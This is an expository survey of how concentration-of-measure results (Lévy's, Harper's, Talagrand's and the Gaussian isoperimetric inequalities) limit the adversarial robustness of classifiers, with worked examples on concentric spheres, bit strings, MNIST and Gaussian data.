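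*Exploiting Excessive Invariance caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness* (2019) describes two ways to attack a classifier that ignores some coordinates. The first rescales the coordinates the classifier uses and adjusts the ignored ones to keep the point on its sphere, which changes the prediction but not the true label. The second changes only the ignored coordinates until the point is on the other sphere, so the true label changes but the prediction stays the same. Only the error-region definition of adversarial examples covers both attacks.

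### Three architectures against the limit

To compare trained networks with the theoretical limit more systematically, Gilmer and colleagues trained 60 networks on the 500-dimensional spheres. They used three designs: the two-layer ReLU network, the quadratic network, and an eight-layer ReLU network with 2,000 units per layer and 29 million parameters. They trained each design on 1,000, 5,000, 10,000 or 100,000 points, or on an unlimited supply of new ones, and ran every combination four times from different random starts.

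Several times during training, Gilmer and colleagues estimated each network's error rate on the inner sphere from a million random points, and the average distance from a point to an error by running attacks from 100 points. All three designs stayed close to the limit Φ⁻¹(1 − μ(E))/√n, so their errors were almost as far from typical points as errors of the same total measure can be. They found it surprising that a network with 29 million parameters behaved so much like the quadratic one.

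Some networks appeared slightly better than the theorem permits, which is possible only because the estimates are noisy and the attack does not always find the nearest error. The true distances are probably somewhat shorter, so the agreement with the limit is probably somewhat less exact. The comparison also leaves out the most accurate networks, because a million samples cannot measure an error rate far below one in a million. The ReLU network with an average distance of 0.18 was one of these, and it fell short of the limit.

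Gilmer and colleagues concluded that, for this dataset, the only way to move the errors substantially farther away is to make them much rarer. Changing the design of the network can't help by itself, because the errors are already about as far away as their total probability allows.

The second is that adversarial examples have no special property that a detector could use to recognise them. Lévy's inequality also applies to the correctly classified points, so almost every point on the sphere is close to one of them. Even if the errors cover 1% of the sphere and form a single cap in 500 dimensions, a random error is on average only 0.015 from a correctly classified point. A random error is therefore also a slightly altered version of an input that the network classifies correctly.

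*Constructing a provably adversarially-robust classifier from a high accuracy one* (2019) compares a defence with the same limit. The defence converts an accurate classifier into one whose adversarial risk is guaranteed not to exceed a target. On the concentric spheres, the largest perturbation the guarantee covers is smaller than the best possible value. The guarantee is least satisfactory when the original classifier's error rate is already far below the target risk, as is usually the case for networks trained on the spheres.

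### Data, design and the gap between the spheres

The theorem relates the distance of the errors to their probability, but it doesn't explain why a network makes errors on such a simple task. Other researchers have used the dataset to look for a cause.

Khoury and Hadfield-Menell (2018), in *On the Geometry of Adversarial Examples*, call the spheres "under-sampled", and 50 million points are very few in 500 dimensions. With 25 million training points on the inner sphere, a new point there is typically about 1.23 away from the nearest one. Khoury and Hadfield-Menell prove that a nearest-neighbour classifier, which copies the label of the closest training point, is robust if the training points are dense enough. On these spheres, their condition requires a training point within 0.3 of every data point, which would take more than 10²⁶⁰ training points.

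With any realistic amount of data, the nearest-neighbour method fails on the outer sphere even without an attacker. Two random points on the outer sphere are about 1.84 apart, but a point on the outer sphere is only about 1.64 from a random point on the inner one. The training point closest to an outer-sphere point is therefore almost always on the inner sphere.

The shortage of data matters less for a method that suits the task. In *A Spectral View of Adversarially Robust Features*, Garg, Sharan and colleagues (2018) link all data points within a chosen distance of each other. They then use an eigenvector of a matrix that describes the links to give each point a number, so that linked points get similar numbers. On the concentric spheres, this produces a nearly perfect and robust classifier from a modest amount of data. The regularity that misleads the nearest-neighbour method helps here,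 because points on the inner sphere have many more close neighbours than points on the outer one. However, the method has to measure the distance between every pair of points, which takes a lot of computation for large datasets.

Gal and Smith (2018), in *Sufficient Conditions for Idealised Models to Have No Adversarial Examples*, point out that the true labels do not change when the spheres rotate, so one can build a model whose output does not change either. Such a model needs only one training point from each sphere. If it classifies those two correctly, it is correct everywhere on both spheres, so there are no adversarial examples on them. Gal and Smith accept that the experiment refutes an earlier hypothesis that adversarial examples always lie where data are rare. They argue that the hypothesis still holds for a model that has all the symmetries of its data and becomes uncertain far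 from the training points. They admit that all the symmetries of real data are very difficult to identify.

The quadratic network's design suits the task better than a ReLU network's. With 50 million training points, the quadratic network reached the perfect solution and the ReLU network did not, but with one million points the quadratic network also fell short. So whether a network makes errors on the spheres depends on its design and its data, while the geometry determines how far away any errors can be.

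The gap between the spheres also matters, although Gilmer and colleagues did not explore it in detail. *Uniform convergence may be unable to explain generalization in deep learning* (2019) reports an experiment with radii of 1 and 1.1. The researchers trained a large ReLU network on 65,536 points, then moved every training point a distance of 0.1 onto the other sphere. The network misclassified all of the moved points. A network trained with an outer radius of 2 made no errors on either the moved points or ordinary test data.

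That experiment was about a different problem, the limits of uniform convergence. Many theories of learning rely on uniform convergence to bound the difference between a classifier's error on a sample and its true error rate, for all likely samples and all classifiers that training might produce. *Uniform Convergence, Adversarial Spheres and a Simple Remedy* (2021) explains why this is difficult on the spheres. Moving every point to the other sphere and switching its label leaves the data distribution unchanged, so the moved training set looks like any other random sample. Yet a network that classifies nearly all new points correctly misclassifies every point in the moved set. A uniform convergence bound has to cover this case, which makes it too weak to be useful.

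Khoury and Hadfield-Menell also use concentric spheres to show that no decision boundary is the most robust in every norm. In the L2 norm, the most robust boundary is the sphere of radius 1.15, which is 0.15 from both classes. The most robust boundary in the L-infinity norm has a different shape, and in 500 dimensions their construction places parts of it only 0.033 from the inner sphere in L2 distance. A network that learned this boundary perfectly would look fragile in an L2 test. Attacks that perturb points in these norms leave the spheres, unlike the manifold attack, so they succeed even against a classifier that makes no errors on valid data.

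### The same comparison on handwritten digits

Gilmer and colleagues were cautious about extending their conclusions to real images, and their check on MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits with 784 pixels each, shows why. Nobody knows the exact distribution of such images, so the researchers could not compute a limit like Lévy's. Instead, they looked for an artificial error region that has a probability of 1% and is as far as possible from typical images.

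They considered half-spaces, the sets of points on one side of a flat cut. On a sphere, every half-space with a given probability is equally far from a typical point, because the data vary equally in all directions. MNIST images vary much more in some directions than in others, and about 100 directions account for most of the variation. The researchers placed one cut perpendicular to the direction of greatest variation, so that 1% of the training images fell beyond it, and measured the result on the test images. For contrast, they made a second cut across a direction in which the images hardly vary. The table compares both half-spaces with the errors of two trained networks, using L2 distances.

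| Error region | Error rate | Average distance |
|---|---|---|
| Half-space, direction of greatest variation | 1% | 6.59 |
| Half-space, direction of little variation | 0.01% | 0.084 |
| Standard convolutional network | 0.7% | 1.3 |
| Adversarially trained network | 1.4% | 5.0 |

A distance of 6.59 is equivalent to turning 43 black pixels white, and a distance of 1.3 to turning fewer than two. Because the first half-space exists, no theorem can guarantee that every error region with a probability of 1% is closer than 6.59 on average. The standard network's errors are only a fifth as far away, even though they are slightly rarer. The error rate alone accounted for most of the networks' vulnerability on the spheres, but it does not on MNIST, where a network could become much more robust without becoming more accurate.

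The adversarially trained network published by Madry and colleagues, for example, makes twice as many errors as the standard network on ordinary images, but the errors are almost four times as far away. Gilmer and colleagues expected the true average distance to the nearest error to be somewhat below 5.0, since attacks can miss that error. Other researchers had already found errors near most images, at distances just beyond those used in the network's training.

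## Harper's theorem for bit strings and Talagrand's inequality for product spaces

Mathematicians have known since 1966 which error region of a given probability lies farthest from typical strings of random bits, but nobody knows this for handwritten digits. In the space of bit strings, all 2ⁿ strings of n bits are equally likely, and the distance between two strings is the Hamming distance, which is the number of bits an attacker must flip to turn one into the other.

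Lawrence Harper proved that Hamming balls have the smallest expansions among sets of the same size. The Hamming ball of radius r around a string contains every string within r flips of it. For example, the ball around the all-zeros string contains the strings with at most r ones. The version of the theorem in Leader's *Intersecting Families* (2025) implies that if a set has at least as many strings as a ball of radius r, its b-expansion has at least as many as a ball of radius r + b. Most sizes fall between those of two balls, and for these the set with the smallest expansion is a full ball plus some strings from the next layer, taken in dictionary order.

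With three bits, the eight strings are the corners of a cube, and we can check the theorem by hand. The ball of radius 1 around 000 consists of 000, 100, 010 and 001. One flip from these reaches every string except 111, so the expansion has seven strings. The four strings that end in 0 form a face of the cube, and one flip from these reaches all eight strings.

For strings of any length, half begin with 0, and flipping the first bit turns any other string into one of these. The half with the fewest ones expands far more slowly. With 1,000 bits, it takes 37 flips to cover 99% of all strings. Unlike on the sphere, the direction of a flat cut through the centre affects how fast the resulting half expands, and expansion is slowest when the cut depends equally on all n bits. *An isoperimetric inequality for Hamming balls and local expansion in hypercubes* (2018) describes Harper's theorem as a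 discrete analogue of the isoperimetric inequality for Gaussian distributions.

### Proof by compression

Leader proves the theorem by induction on the number of bits. The proof uses the simplicial order, which lists strings by their number of ones and breaks ties in dictionary order. For three bits, the order is 000, 100, 010, 001, 110, 101, 011, 111. Leader aims to turn any set A into the first |A| strings of this order without ever enlarging its 1-expansion.

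1. Choose a bit and split A into the strings where it is 0 and those where it is 1. Without the chosen bit, each part is a set of strings of n − 1 bits.
2. Replace each part with equally many strings from the start of the simplicial order on n − 1 bits.
3. On each side of the split, the expansion of A is the expansion of that side's part together with a copy of the other part. By the induction hypothesis, the replacement does not enlarge the first of these sets. Afterwards one of the two sets contains the other, so their union is as small as their sizes allow.
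4. Repeat with other bits until nothing changes. The process must end, because every change moves strings towards the start of the order.

The result is either the first |A| strings of the order or one exceptional set, whose expansion is easy to compare directly with theirs. With three bits, the exceptional set is a face of the cube. No compression changes it, and it expands to eight strings, while the first four strings of the order expand to seven.

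Keevash and Long (2018), in *Stability for vertex isoperimetry in the cube*, proved that sets whose boundary is close to the minimum are close to Hamming balls, in a slightly generalised sense. *Vertex-isoperimetric stability in the hypercube* (2018) contains a similar result. A set of errors that expands almost as slowly as Harper's theorem allows must therefore be close to such a ball.

### A thousand bits and 1% error

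Suppose a classifier mislabels 1% of all strings of 1,000 bits, and the mislabeled strings form a ball around the all-zeros string. The number of ones in a random string has mean 500 and standard deviation √1000/2, or 15.8. The 1% of strings with the fewest ones have at most about 463 ones, so the ball's radius is about 463.

Each flip can change a single 1 to a 0. With 37 flips, the attacker can reach an error from any string with at most 500 ones, which covers about half of all strings. With 74 flips, the limit rises to 537 ones, which covers 99%. By comparison, two random strings typically differ in 500 places. By Harper's theorem, no other error set of the same size requires more flips to reach from half or from 99% of strings. As on the sphere, the required number of flips grows slowly as accuracy improves. With an error rate of one in a million, about 75 flips are enough to reach an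 error from half of all strings.

For large n, the number of flips that raises the error rate from μ to an adversarial risk of μ' is at most about

√n·(Φ⁻¹(μ') − Φ⁻¹(μ))/2.

Diochnos and colleagues derived this formula from Harper's theorem and a 1967 refinement by Nigmatullin. They also proved a bound that holds for every n, with μ at most one half and μ' at least one half:

√(n·ln(1/μ)/2) + √(n·ln(1/(1 − μ'))/2).

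The table gives their results for a classifier with 1% error. Direct calculations for 1,000, 10,000 and 100,000 bits closely matched the large-n figures.

| Attacker's goal | Flips, large n | Flips, every n | Large-n figure at n = 1,000 | Every-n figure at n = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raise the risk to 50% | 1.17√n | 1.52√n | 37 | 48 |
| Raise the risk to 99% | 2.34√n | 3.04√n | 74 | 96 |
| Reach an error from every string (average flips) | 1.17√n | 1.53√n | 37 | 48 |

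The every-n figures are higher because the proof replaces the exact probabilities of the binomial distribution with a simpler exponential bound.

### How far away the errors of learned rules are

There is no reason to expect a learned classifier's errors to form a ball. In the earlier example of a monotone conjunction that checks 7 bits, the nearest error was about 3.5 flips away on average. If the errors formed a ball of the same probability among strings of 1,000 bits, it would be about 38 flips away. The distance of 3.5 does not grow with n, because the attacker only has to change bits among the seven that the classifier checks.

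Diochnos and colleagues measured such distances for two learning algorithms on strings of 100 bits. One of them, FIND-S, starts with a rule that checks all 100 bits. For each training example with true label 1, it drops from the rule every bit that is 0 in that example. They gave it 7,232 random examples, enough to guarantee an error rate of at most 1% with 95% confidence. They repeated the experiment 500 times for each of 30 sizes of true rule and tested every learned classifier on 10,000 random strings.

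FIND-S always learned true rules of up to 8 bits exactly, so there were no errors to reach. True rules of 20 bits or more output 1 so rarely that the training set almost never contained an example labeled 1. The learned classifier therefore still checked all 100 bits, and an attacker needed about 50 flips to change its prediction or to succeed under the corrupted-instance definition. Reaching an error took only about half as many flips as the true rule had bits, or 10 for a 20-bit rule.

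As in the 7-bit example, the attacker only has to turn on the missing bits of the shorter rule.

The second algorithm, the swapping algorithm, comes from Leslie Valiant's work on evolution as a form of learning. It adds, removes or exchanges one bit at a time and keeps changes that improve accuracy. In this experiment its rules could have at most 8 bits, so when the true rule was longer than that, the learned rule was shorter than the true one and the definitions gave much more similar distances. For true rules of 20 bits or more, the distances were almost equal, at about 4 flips.

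Both algorithms' errors are much closer to typical strings than Harper's theorem requires. For a 20-bit true rule, the FIND-S classifier's error rate is about one in a million. Among 100-bit strings, a ball with that probability would be about 24 flips from a typical string, but the actual errors are 10 flips away. For the swapping algorithm's 8-bit rules, the ball would be about 13 flips away and the actual errors are about 4.

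### Talagrand's bound for any product distribution

Harper's theorem requires fair, independent bits, but a product distribution requires only independence. Each of an input's n parts can have its own distribution over any set of values, such as letters, real numbers or whole training examples. The size of an attack is the number of parts it changes, however large each change is.

For every product distribution and every set S, Talagrand proved that

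μ(S_b) ≥ 1 − exp(−b²/n)/μ(S).

His proof adds one part at a time. To move an input into S, an attacker can keep the last part and change only earlier ones. Alternatively, the attacker can pay 1 to replace the last part with whichever value makes the rest of the task easiest. Talagrand considers the cheaper option for every value of the last part and shows that each added part multiplies a bound on the average of exp(t × distance) by at most exp(t²/4). For n parts this gives

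average of exp(t × distance to S) ≤ exp(nt²/4)/μ(S).

The probability that the distance is at least b is therefore at most exp(nt²/4 − tb)/μ(S). Setting t = 2b/n gives the bound. The same argument works if changing part i adds aᵢ to the distance instead of 1, except that the sum of the aᵢ² replaces n.

For n = 1,000 and 1% error, 96 changes are enough to reach 99% of inputs, compared with 74 under Harper's theorem. The bound is informative only beyond 68 changes, because with fewer changes its right-hand side is negative.

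### The average distance from McDiarmid's inequality

McDiarmid's inequality gives better results for moderate distances. It applies to any function of n independent variables whose value changes by at most 1 when a single variable changes. If the function has average a, its value is at most a − s with probability at most exp(−2s²/n), and the same bound holds for the probability that its value is at least a + s.

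The distance from a random input to S is such a function. It is zero on S itself, which is a below its average, so μ(S) ≤ exp(−2a²/n). Mahloujifar and colleagues use this argument to bound the average distance:

a ≤ √(n·ln(1/μ(S))/2).

In the example, this is 48 changes, whereas the average is about 37 when the errors form a ball in the space of fair bits. Applying the inequality in the other direction shows that the distance is at least 48 + s with probability at most exp(−2s²/n). Talagrand obtained the same result by refining his own method. The table compares the guaranteed adversarial risk for n = 1,000 and 1% error.

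| Changes allowed | Harper (fair bits only) | Talagrand's simple bound | McDiarmid's inequality |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 58% | none | none |
| 60 | 93% | none | 25% |
| 80 | 99.7% | 83% | 87% |
| 96 | 99.99% | 99% | 99% |

The gap between 74 and 96 arises because the larger number comes from a formula that covers every product distribution. It doesn't mean that some other product distribution needs 96 changes. Diochnos and colleagues' formula for every n also gives 96, although it applies only to fair bits. Talagrand remarked that fair bits are intuitively the worst case, and he proved a sharper bound for biased bits. If each bit is 1 with probability p, the distances for long strings are proportional to √(p(1 − p)). With p = 0.1, they are 40% shorter than for fair bits.

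These bounds require the coordinates to be independent. Suppose that all n bits are copies of a single coin toss, so that only the all-zeros and all-ones strings occur. If a classifier errs only on the all-ones string, its error rate is 50%, but the other half of the inputs are n bit flips away from an error.

### Robust learning against log n flips

These theorems do not rule out robust classifiers, because a classifier's ordinary error rate can be very small. For strings of 1,000 bits, Harper's theorem permits an adversarial risk of 1% at 10 flips if the ordinary error rate is below about 0.15%. Whether an algorithm can learn such a classifier from a reasonable number of examples is a separate question.

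Gourdeau, Kanade and colleagues (2019), in *On the Hardness of Robust Classification*, studied this question with the error-region definition. They call a class of rules robustly learnable against ρ flips if some algorithm can, with probability at least 1 − δ, find a classifier whose adversarial risk at distance ρ is at most ε, using a number of random examples polynomial in n, 1/ε and 1/δ. For monotone conjunctions on uniformly random strings, they found that the largest number of flips that allows robust learning is of order log n.

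The positive result uses the same algorithm as FIND-S and considers two cases:

- If the true rule is short, at most a constant times log n bits, examples labelled 1 are common enough for the algorithm to learn the rule exactly. The classifier then has no errors.
- If the true rule is longer, the algorithm may keep too many bits, but it never drops a correct one. The classifier can therefore err only where the true rule outputs 1. Almost every string has too many zeros among the rule's bits for an attacker to get there with log n flips.

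For 1,000 bits and 10 flips, a direct calculation shows that true rules of 35 bits or more fall into the second case, with a risk below 1%. About 340 billion examples are enough to learn every shorter rule exactly with 95% confidence. This number grows only polynomially with n, but it is still far more than any practical dataset of this kind would contain.

The proof also covers non-uniform distributions. Gourdeau and colleagues require only that flipping one bit never changes a string's probability by more than a fixed factor. Independent, moderately biased bits satisfy this condition, as do some distributions with dependent bits.

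The negative result can be illustrated with two possible true rules that check separate sets of 40 bits, each outputting 1 only when all its bits are on. Each rule outputs 1 on about one string in a trillion, so a million random examples will almost certainly all be labelled 0 under both, and the learner cannot tell which rule is true. An attacker with 20 flips can still change about half of all strings so that all the bits of one rule are on while the other rule outputs 0. Any classifier is wrong about the resulting string under one of the two rules. Gourdeau and colleagues show that whenever the number of flips grows faster than log n, this construction makes every algorithm that uses polynomially many random examples fail.

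This limit is much lower than the √n of Harper's theorem. For a million bits, the base-2 logarithm is about 20, while raising the risk from 1% to 50% can take about 1,160 flips. Harper's theorem applies to every classifier that makes errors, whatever the true rule, whereas the learning result shows that for each algorithm there is some true rule that random examples do not reveal. A learner that can query the labels of strings of its choice avoids this problem by starting from the all-ones string, turning off one bit at a time and checking whether the label changes. After n queries it has identified the rule exactly, so no number of flips can produce an error.

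Gourdeau and colleagues prove that, for arbitrary distributions, an adversary who can flip one bit prevents efficient robust learning of every class of rules except trivial ones. In their example, the first two bits of every input are equal, and the true label is either the first bit or the second. No amount of data can show which. A classifier that copies the first bit has an error rate of zero in both cases. But if the true label is the second bit, flipping either of the two bits always produces an error. Concentration plays no role in this failure, because the error region has probability zero before the attack.

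*Sample Complexity Bounds for Robustly Learning Decision Lists against Evasion Attacks* (2022) extends the positive result to decision lists, a richer class of rules that label an input according to the first test it passes in a series. Under the same condition on the distribution, a polynomial number of examples is enough to learn decision lists robustly against log n flips. The paper also proves that the number of examples needed for monotone conjunctions must grow exponentially with the number of flips. *Sample Complexity of Robust Learning against Evasion Attacks* (2023) likewise identifies log n as essentially the threshold for conjunctions.

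The proof that decision lists are robust needs an upper bound on the size of the expansion of the set where the classifier might err, whereas Harper's theorem gives a lower bound for any set. The 2022 paper provides such an upper bound for sets of strings that satisfy several conditions, each requiring at least one of certain bits to have a given value.

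## Half-spaces as the worst case for Gaussian data

Random bits have a continuous counterpart in Gaussian data, where each of an input's n coordinates is an independent normal variable with mean 0 and standard deviation σ. Distance is now the L2 distance. Write γ(A) for the probability of a set A. For every set A and every distance ε,

γ(A_ε) ≥ Φ(Φ⁻¹(γ(A)) + ε/σ),

with equality when A is a half-space. This is the Gaussian isoperimetric inequality of Sudakov and Tsirelson and of Borell.

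To check the equality, let A be the set of points whose first coordinate is at most h, so that γ(A) = Φ(h/σ). Expanding A by ε moves the cut from h to h + ε, which raises the probability to Φ((h + ε)/σ). The other n − 1 coordinates don't affect either probability. The same result holds for a cut in any direction because the distribution is rotationally symmetric.

### Proofs from the sphere and from the cube

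The original proofs obtain the inequality as a limit of Lévy's. Rosales (2014) outlines the idea in *Isoperimetric and stable sets for log-concave perturbations of Gaussian measures*. For σ = 1, it works as follows.

1. Take a sphere of radius √m in m dimensions, with m much larger than n, and keep only the first n coordinates of each point. As m grows, the distribution of these n numbers approaches the Gaussian one.
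2. For a set A in n dimensions, let A' contain every point of the sphere whose first n coordinates lie in A. Dropping coordinates never increases a distance, so the ε-expansion of A' stays within the points whose first n coordinates lie in A_ε.
3. By Lévy's inequality, A' expands at least as much as a cap of equal probability. The sphere is so large that it is nearly flat over a distance of ε, so expanding the cap moves its edge by almost exactly ε. In the limit, the cap becomes a half-space.

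A limit argument like this can't show whether half-spaces are the only optimal sets. Rosales credits Carlen and Kerce with proving that they are, apart from differences of probability zero.

Bobkov (1997), in *An Isoperimetric Inequality on the Discrete Cube*, started from a single random bit instead. Let I(p) be the rate at which a half-space of probability p gains probability as it begins to expand, again for σ = 1. This rate equals the standard normal density at Φ⁻¹(p). Bobkov proved that for any two numbers a and b between 0 and 1,

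I((a + b)/2) ≤ ½√(I(a)² + (a − b)²/4) + ½√(I(b)² + (a − b)²/4).

Induction extends this to strings of any number of bits. Each Gaussian coordinate is the limit of a sum of k bits, each +1 or −1, divided by √k. As k grows, the inequality for bits becomes an inequality for Gaussian data, under which expanding any set A increases its probability at a rate of at least I(γ(A)). Adding up many tiny expansions gives the formula for any ε. The result is exact for Gaussian data, although the inequality for bits is not exact for Hamming balls. In long strings, their boundary is about √2 times as large as Bobkov's bound requires.

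### Where the dimension enters

The number of dimensions does not appear in the formula. If a classifier's errors form a half-space with a probability of 1%, the median point is 2.33σ from an error whether the data has three dimensions or three million. The length of a typical point does grow with the number of dimensions n. It is about σ√n, because the squares of the n coordinates add up to about nσ².

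With n = 3,072, σ = 1 and an error rate of 1%, the argument of Φ starts at Φ⁻¹(0.01) = −2.33. Expanding the error set by 4.65 raises the argument to +2.33 and the probability to 99%. At least 99% of points therefore lie within 4.65 of an error. By comparison, a typical point has length 55, and two random points are about 78 apart.

| Dimension | Typical length | Distance covering 99% of points | Distance as a share of length |
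|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.7 | 4.65 | 269% |
| 784 | 28 | 4.65 | 17% |
| 3,072 | 55 | 4.65 | 8.4% |
| 150,528 | 388 | 4.65 | 1.2% |

In high dimensions, the last column agrees with the distances for the sphere of radius 1 because nearly all Gaussian points have almost the same length.

The distance to the nearest error also varies little from point to point. Aubrun and colleagues used their results on the sphere to derive a Gaussian bound for any function that changes by at most 1 when a point moves by 1. This includes the distance to the error region. With σ = 1, that distance differs from its average by t or more with probability at most exp(−t²/2). For at least 99% of points, it is therefore within 3.03 of the average, however rare errors are and whatever the shape of the error region.

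### Noisy copies of real images

Noisy copies of a single photograph follow a Gaussian distribution centred on it if the noise is Gaussian, even though photographs themselves do not. The inequality therefore applies to real networks. If a network mislabels a share μ of the noisy copies, and μ is below one half, the median distance from a noisy copy to the nearest error is at most −σΦ⁻¹(μ), where σ is the standard deviation of the noise.

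Ford and colleagues compared five networks with this limit on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. They drew 1,000 noisy copies of each test image and attacked every copy. The median distances they found from the noisy copies to errors were already close to the largest the inequality allows. Adversarial training increased these distances, but mainly by reducing the error rate under noise.

Moving the errors much farther away requires extremely low error rates. With noise of standard deviation 0.6 on ImageNet, a median distance above 5 requires an error rate below 10⁻¹⁵. People can hardly see changes of length 5 in such images.

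The limit applies to the noisy copies, and the original image can behave differently. Ford and colleagues tested Madry and colleagues' adversarially trained MNIST network, which resists small changes to clean images better than an ordinary network. Under noise of standard deviation 0.3, it was 78.2% accurate, compared with 96.9% for the ordinary network.

### Unequal variances

Real data vary more in some directions than in others. Suppose the coordinates are still independent and normal but have different standard deviations, the largest being σ₁. Any such point is a standard Gaussian point with each coordinate multiplied by its standard deviation. Moving the standard point by ε/σ₁ moves the rescaled point by at most ε, so the inequality still holds with σ₁ in place of σ. Prescott and colleagues proved this as part of a more general theorem. They also showed that the bound is exact for a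 half-space whose boundary is perpendicular to the direction of largest variance.

The typical length of a point depends on all the variances, but the bound depends only on the largest. For a fixed error rate, the size of the bound relative to the typical length therefore depends on the total variance divided by the largest variance, which acts as an effective dimension. In the next table, the total variance stays at 3,072, so the typical length stays at 55, but the variance is divided equally among fewer directions. The error rate is again 1%.

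| Directions with variance | Standard deviation in each | Distance covering 99% of points | Distance as a share of length |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3,072 | 1 | 4.65 | 8.4% |
| 300 | 3.2 | 14.9 | 27% |
| 30 | 10.1 | 47.1 | 85% |

With 30 directions the guarantee is almost useless, even though each input has 3,072 coordinates. A classifier benefits from this weakness only if its errors lie far out along a direction of large variance, as with the first of Gilmer and colleagues' two half-spaces for MNIST.

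### Two Gaussian classes

So far the error rate has been given in advance. A simple classification task shows what happens when the classifier can make it very small. Two equally common classes are centred at θ and −θ, both with standard deviation σ in every direction. Their distributions overlap everywhere, so an input's position does not determine its true label. This example therefore uses the corrupted-instance definition, and an input's true label is the class that produced it.

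The best classifier is linear and checks on which side of the midpoint an input lies, measured along the line through the two centres. Along that line, the inputs of one class are normal with mean ‖θ‖ and standard deviation σ, where ‖θ‖ is the length of θ. The classifier therefore errs with probability

Φ(−‖θ‖/σ),

and an attacker who can move inputs by ε raises this to Φ(−(‖θ‖ − ε)/σ). The table gives both rates for n = 3,072 and σ = 1.

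| ‖θ‖ | Typical length of an input | Error rate | Error rate under changes of length 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.33 | 55 | 1% | 37% |
| 10 | 56 | 8 × 10⁻²⁴ | 6 × 10⁻¹⁶ |
| 55.4 | 78 | 10⁻⁶⁶⁹ | 10⁻⁶²² |

In the first row, no classifier can have an error rate below 1%, and nearly all inputs are close to an error relative to their length. In the last row, ‖θ‖ equals √n. If ‖θ‖ keeps growing in proportion to √n, the error rate shrinks exponentially with dimension, while the distance to the nearest error stays a fixed fraction of an input's length. In that row, even an attacker who can move inputs halfway to the boundary has only about a 10⁻¹⁶⁹ probability of success.

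In all three rows, each class is equally concentrated and the errors within a class form a half-space, so the isoperimetric inequality holds with equality. Concentration therefore makes a classifier vulnerable only when the error rate is large enough to make the distance in the formula small. The classes can plausibly move further apart as the dimension increases if every coordinate adds some evidence about the class. *Unique properties of adversarially trained linear classifiers on Gaussian data* (2020) uses a model of this kind, in which the lowest possible error rate tends to zero as the dimension increases.

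A classifier learned from a few examples can be far from this optimum. In *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data*, Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues (2018) studied the same two classes with ‖θ‖ = √n and more noise. They estimated θ by reversing the sign of the training examples from the second class and then averaging all the examples. When the standard deviation is at most a constant times n^(1/4), a single example is enough for an error rate of at most 1%.

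For n = 3,072 and σ = 4.8, a classifier learned from one example typically errs on about 1% of inputs, and the median distance from an input to the nearest error is 11. With 100 examples, the error rate falls to about 10⁻²⁵ and the median distance rises to 50, close to the best possible 55. Accuracy on an ordinary test set would rise from 99% to 100%, while the median distance more than quadruples.

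Schmidt and colleagues proved their results for an attacker who can change every coordinate by up to ε. At the highest noise level they allow, and for ε of up to about a quarter, a number of examples proportional to ε²√n is enough for a robust error rate of 1%. With fewer than a constant times ε²√n/log n examples, no learning algorithm does appreciably better against this attacker than always giving the same label. They found a similar gap on CIFAR-10, where an adversarially trained network classified attacked training images almost perfectly but reached only 47% accuracy on attacked test images.

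### Dohmatob's bound for a single class

Two well-separated classes together do not form a concentrated space. A classifier that gives every input the same label is wrong on half of them, but no attack can change its answer on the other half. *Limitations of Adversarial Robustness* (Dohmatob, 2018) therefore bounds the robustness of each class separately.

Suppose that a classifier mislabels a share p of a class, with p above zero. For a Gaussian class with standard deviation σ and for ε of at least σ√(2·ln(1/p)), the share of the class that stays correctly labelled under every change of length up to ε is at most

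exp(−(ε − σ√(2·ln(1/p)))²/(2σ²)).

The proof uses an inequality of Talagrand's about the cost of moving probability. To turn the class's distribution μ into another distribution ν, one has to move probability from place to place. If one does this as cheaply as possible, the root-mean-square distance is at most σ√(2·KL(ν‖μ)), where KL is the relative entropy, a standard measure of how much ν differs from μ. The bound then takes three steps:

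1. Let B contain the inputs that the classifier gives a wrong label for this class, and C the inputs farther than ε from B. Restricting μ to B produces a distribution with relative entropy ln(1/p), and restricting it to C produces one with relative entropy ln(1/μ(C)).
2. Every point of B is at least ε from every point of C. Turning one restricted distribution into the other, by way of μ, therefore costs at least ε, which gives ε ≤ σ√(2·ln(1/p)) + σ√(2·ln(1/μ(C))).
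3. Solving for μ(C), the share of inputs that remain safe, gives the bound.

The argument gives a looser bound than the isoperimetric inequality. At 1% error, it puts 99% of the class within 6.07σ of an error, instead of 4.65σ. Dohmatob also bounds the average distance by σ√(2·ln(1/p)) + σ√(π/2), which is 4.29σ at 1% error, whereas the largest possible average is 2.33σ. The main theorem as printed omits the 2 under the first root, which makes it false for very rare errors. If the errors form a half-space with a probability of one in a billion, the average distance is 6.00σ, above the printed bound of 5.81σ.

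In return, the proof works for any distribution that satisfies Talagrand's inequality. Examples include Gaussian classes with unequal variances, where σ is the largest standard deviation, and uniform points on a sphere. The inequality also holds after any transformation that stretches distances by at most a fixed factor, with σ multiplied by that factor, so the proof covers uniform points in the unit cube. The sharper inequality holds for some of these distributions too. Rosales describes a result of Bakry and Ledoux for densities that equal a Gaussian density times a factor whose logarithm is concave. Sets expand at least as fast under such a density as half-spaces do under the Gaussian one, so the 4.65σ figure still applies.

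Dohmatob summarises the theorem as showing that any classifier can be fooled with high probability once changes to the input slightly exceed the natural noise level in the data. This holds only if the error rate is not too small. For the two classes with ‖θ‖ = 55.4σ, the bound starts to apply at changes of 55.5σ, which are already large enough to move a typical input to the boundary.

### Certificates from Gaussian noise

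Half-spaces are also the worst case in randomised smoothing, a method for making classifiers robust. The smoothed classifier adds Gaussian noise to an input many times and outputs the label that the original classifier gives most often. Suppose that the original classifier gives one label to a share p of the noisy copies of x, with p above one half. If an attacker moves x by a vector δ, the whole cloud of noisy copies moves with it. The density at each point changes by a factor that depends only on the point's position along the direction of δ. Of all regions that held a share p of the old cloud, the one that holds least of the new cloud is therefore a half-space. The label's new share is at least

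Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − ‖δ‖/σ).

This is the isoperimetric formula with a minus sign. It is above one half whenever ‖δ‖ is less than σΦ⁻¹(p), so no perturbation within that radius can change the smoothed classifier's prediction. Lange, Marcussen and Vasilyan (2026), in *Geometrically Constrained Learning I*, credit Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter with a sharp analysis of this guarantee.

With σ = 0.1 and p = 99%, the radius is 0.23. If the original classifier misclassifies the other 1% of noisy copies, the isoperimetric inequality also implies that the median noisy copy is at most 0.23 from an error. So 0.23 is both an upper limit on the original classifier's robustness at the median noisy copy and a lower limit on the smoothed classifier's robustness at the clean image.

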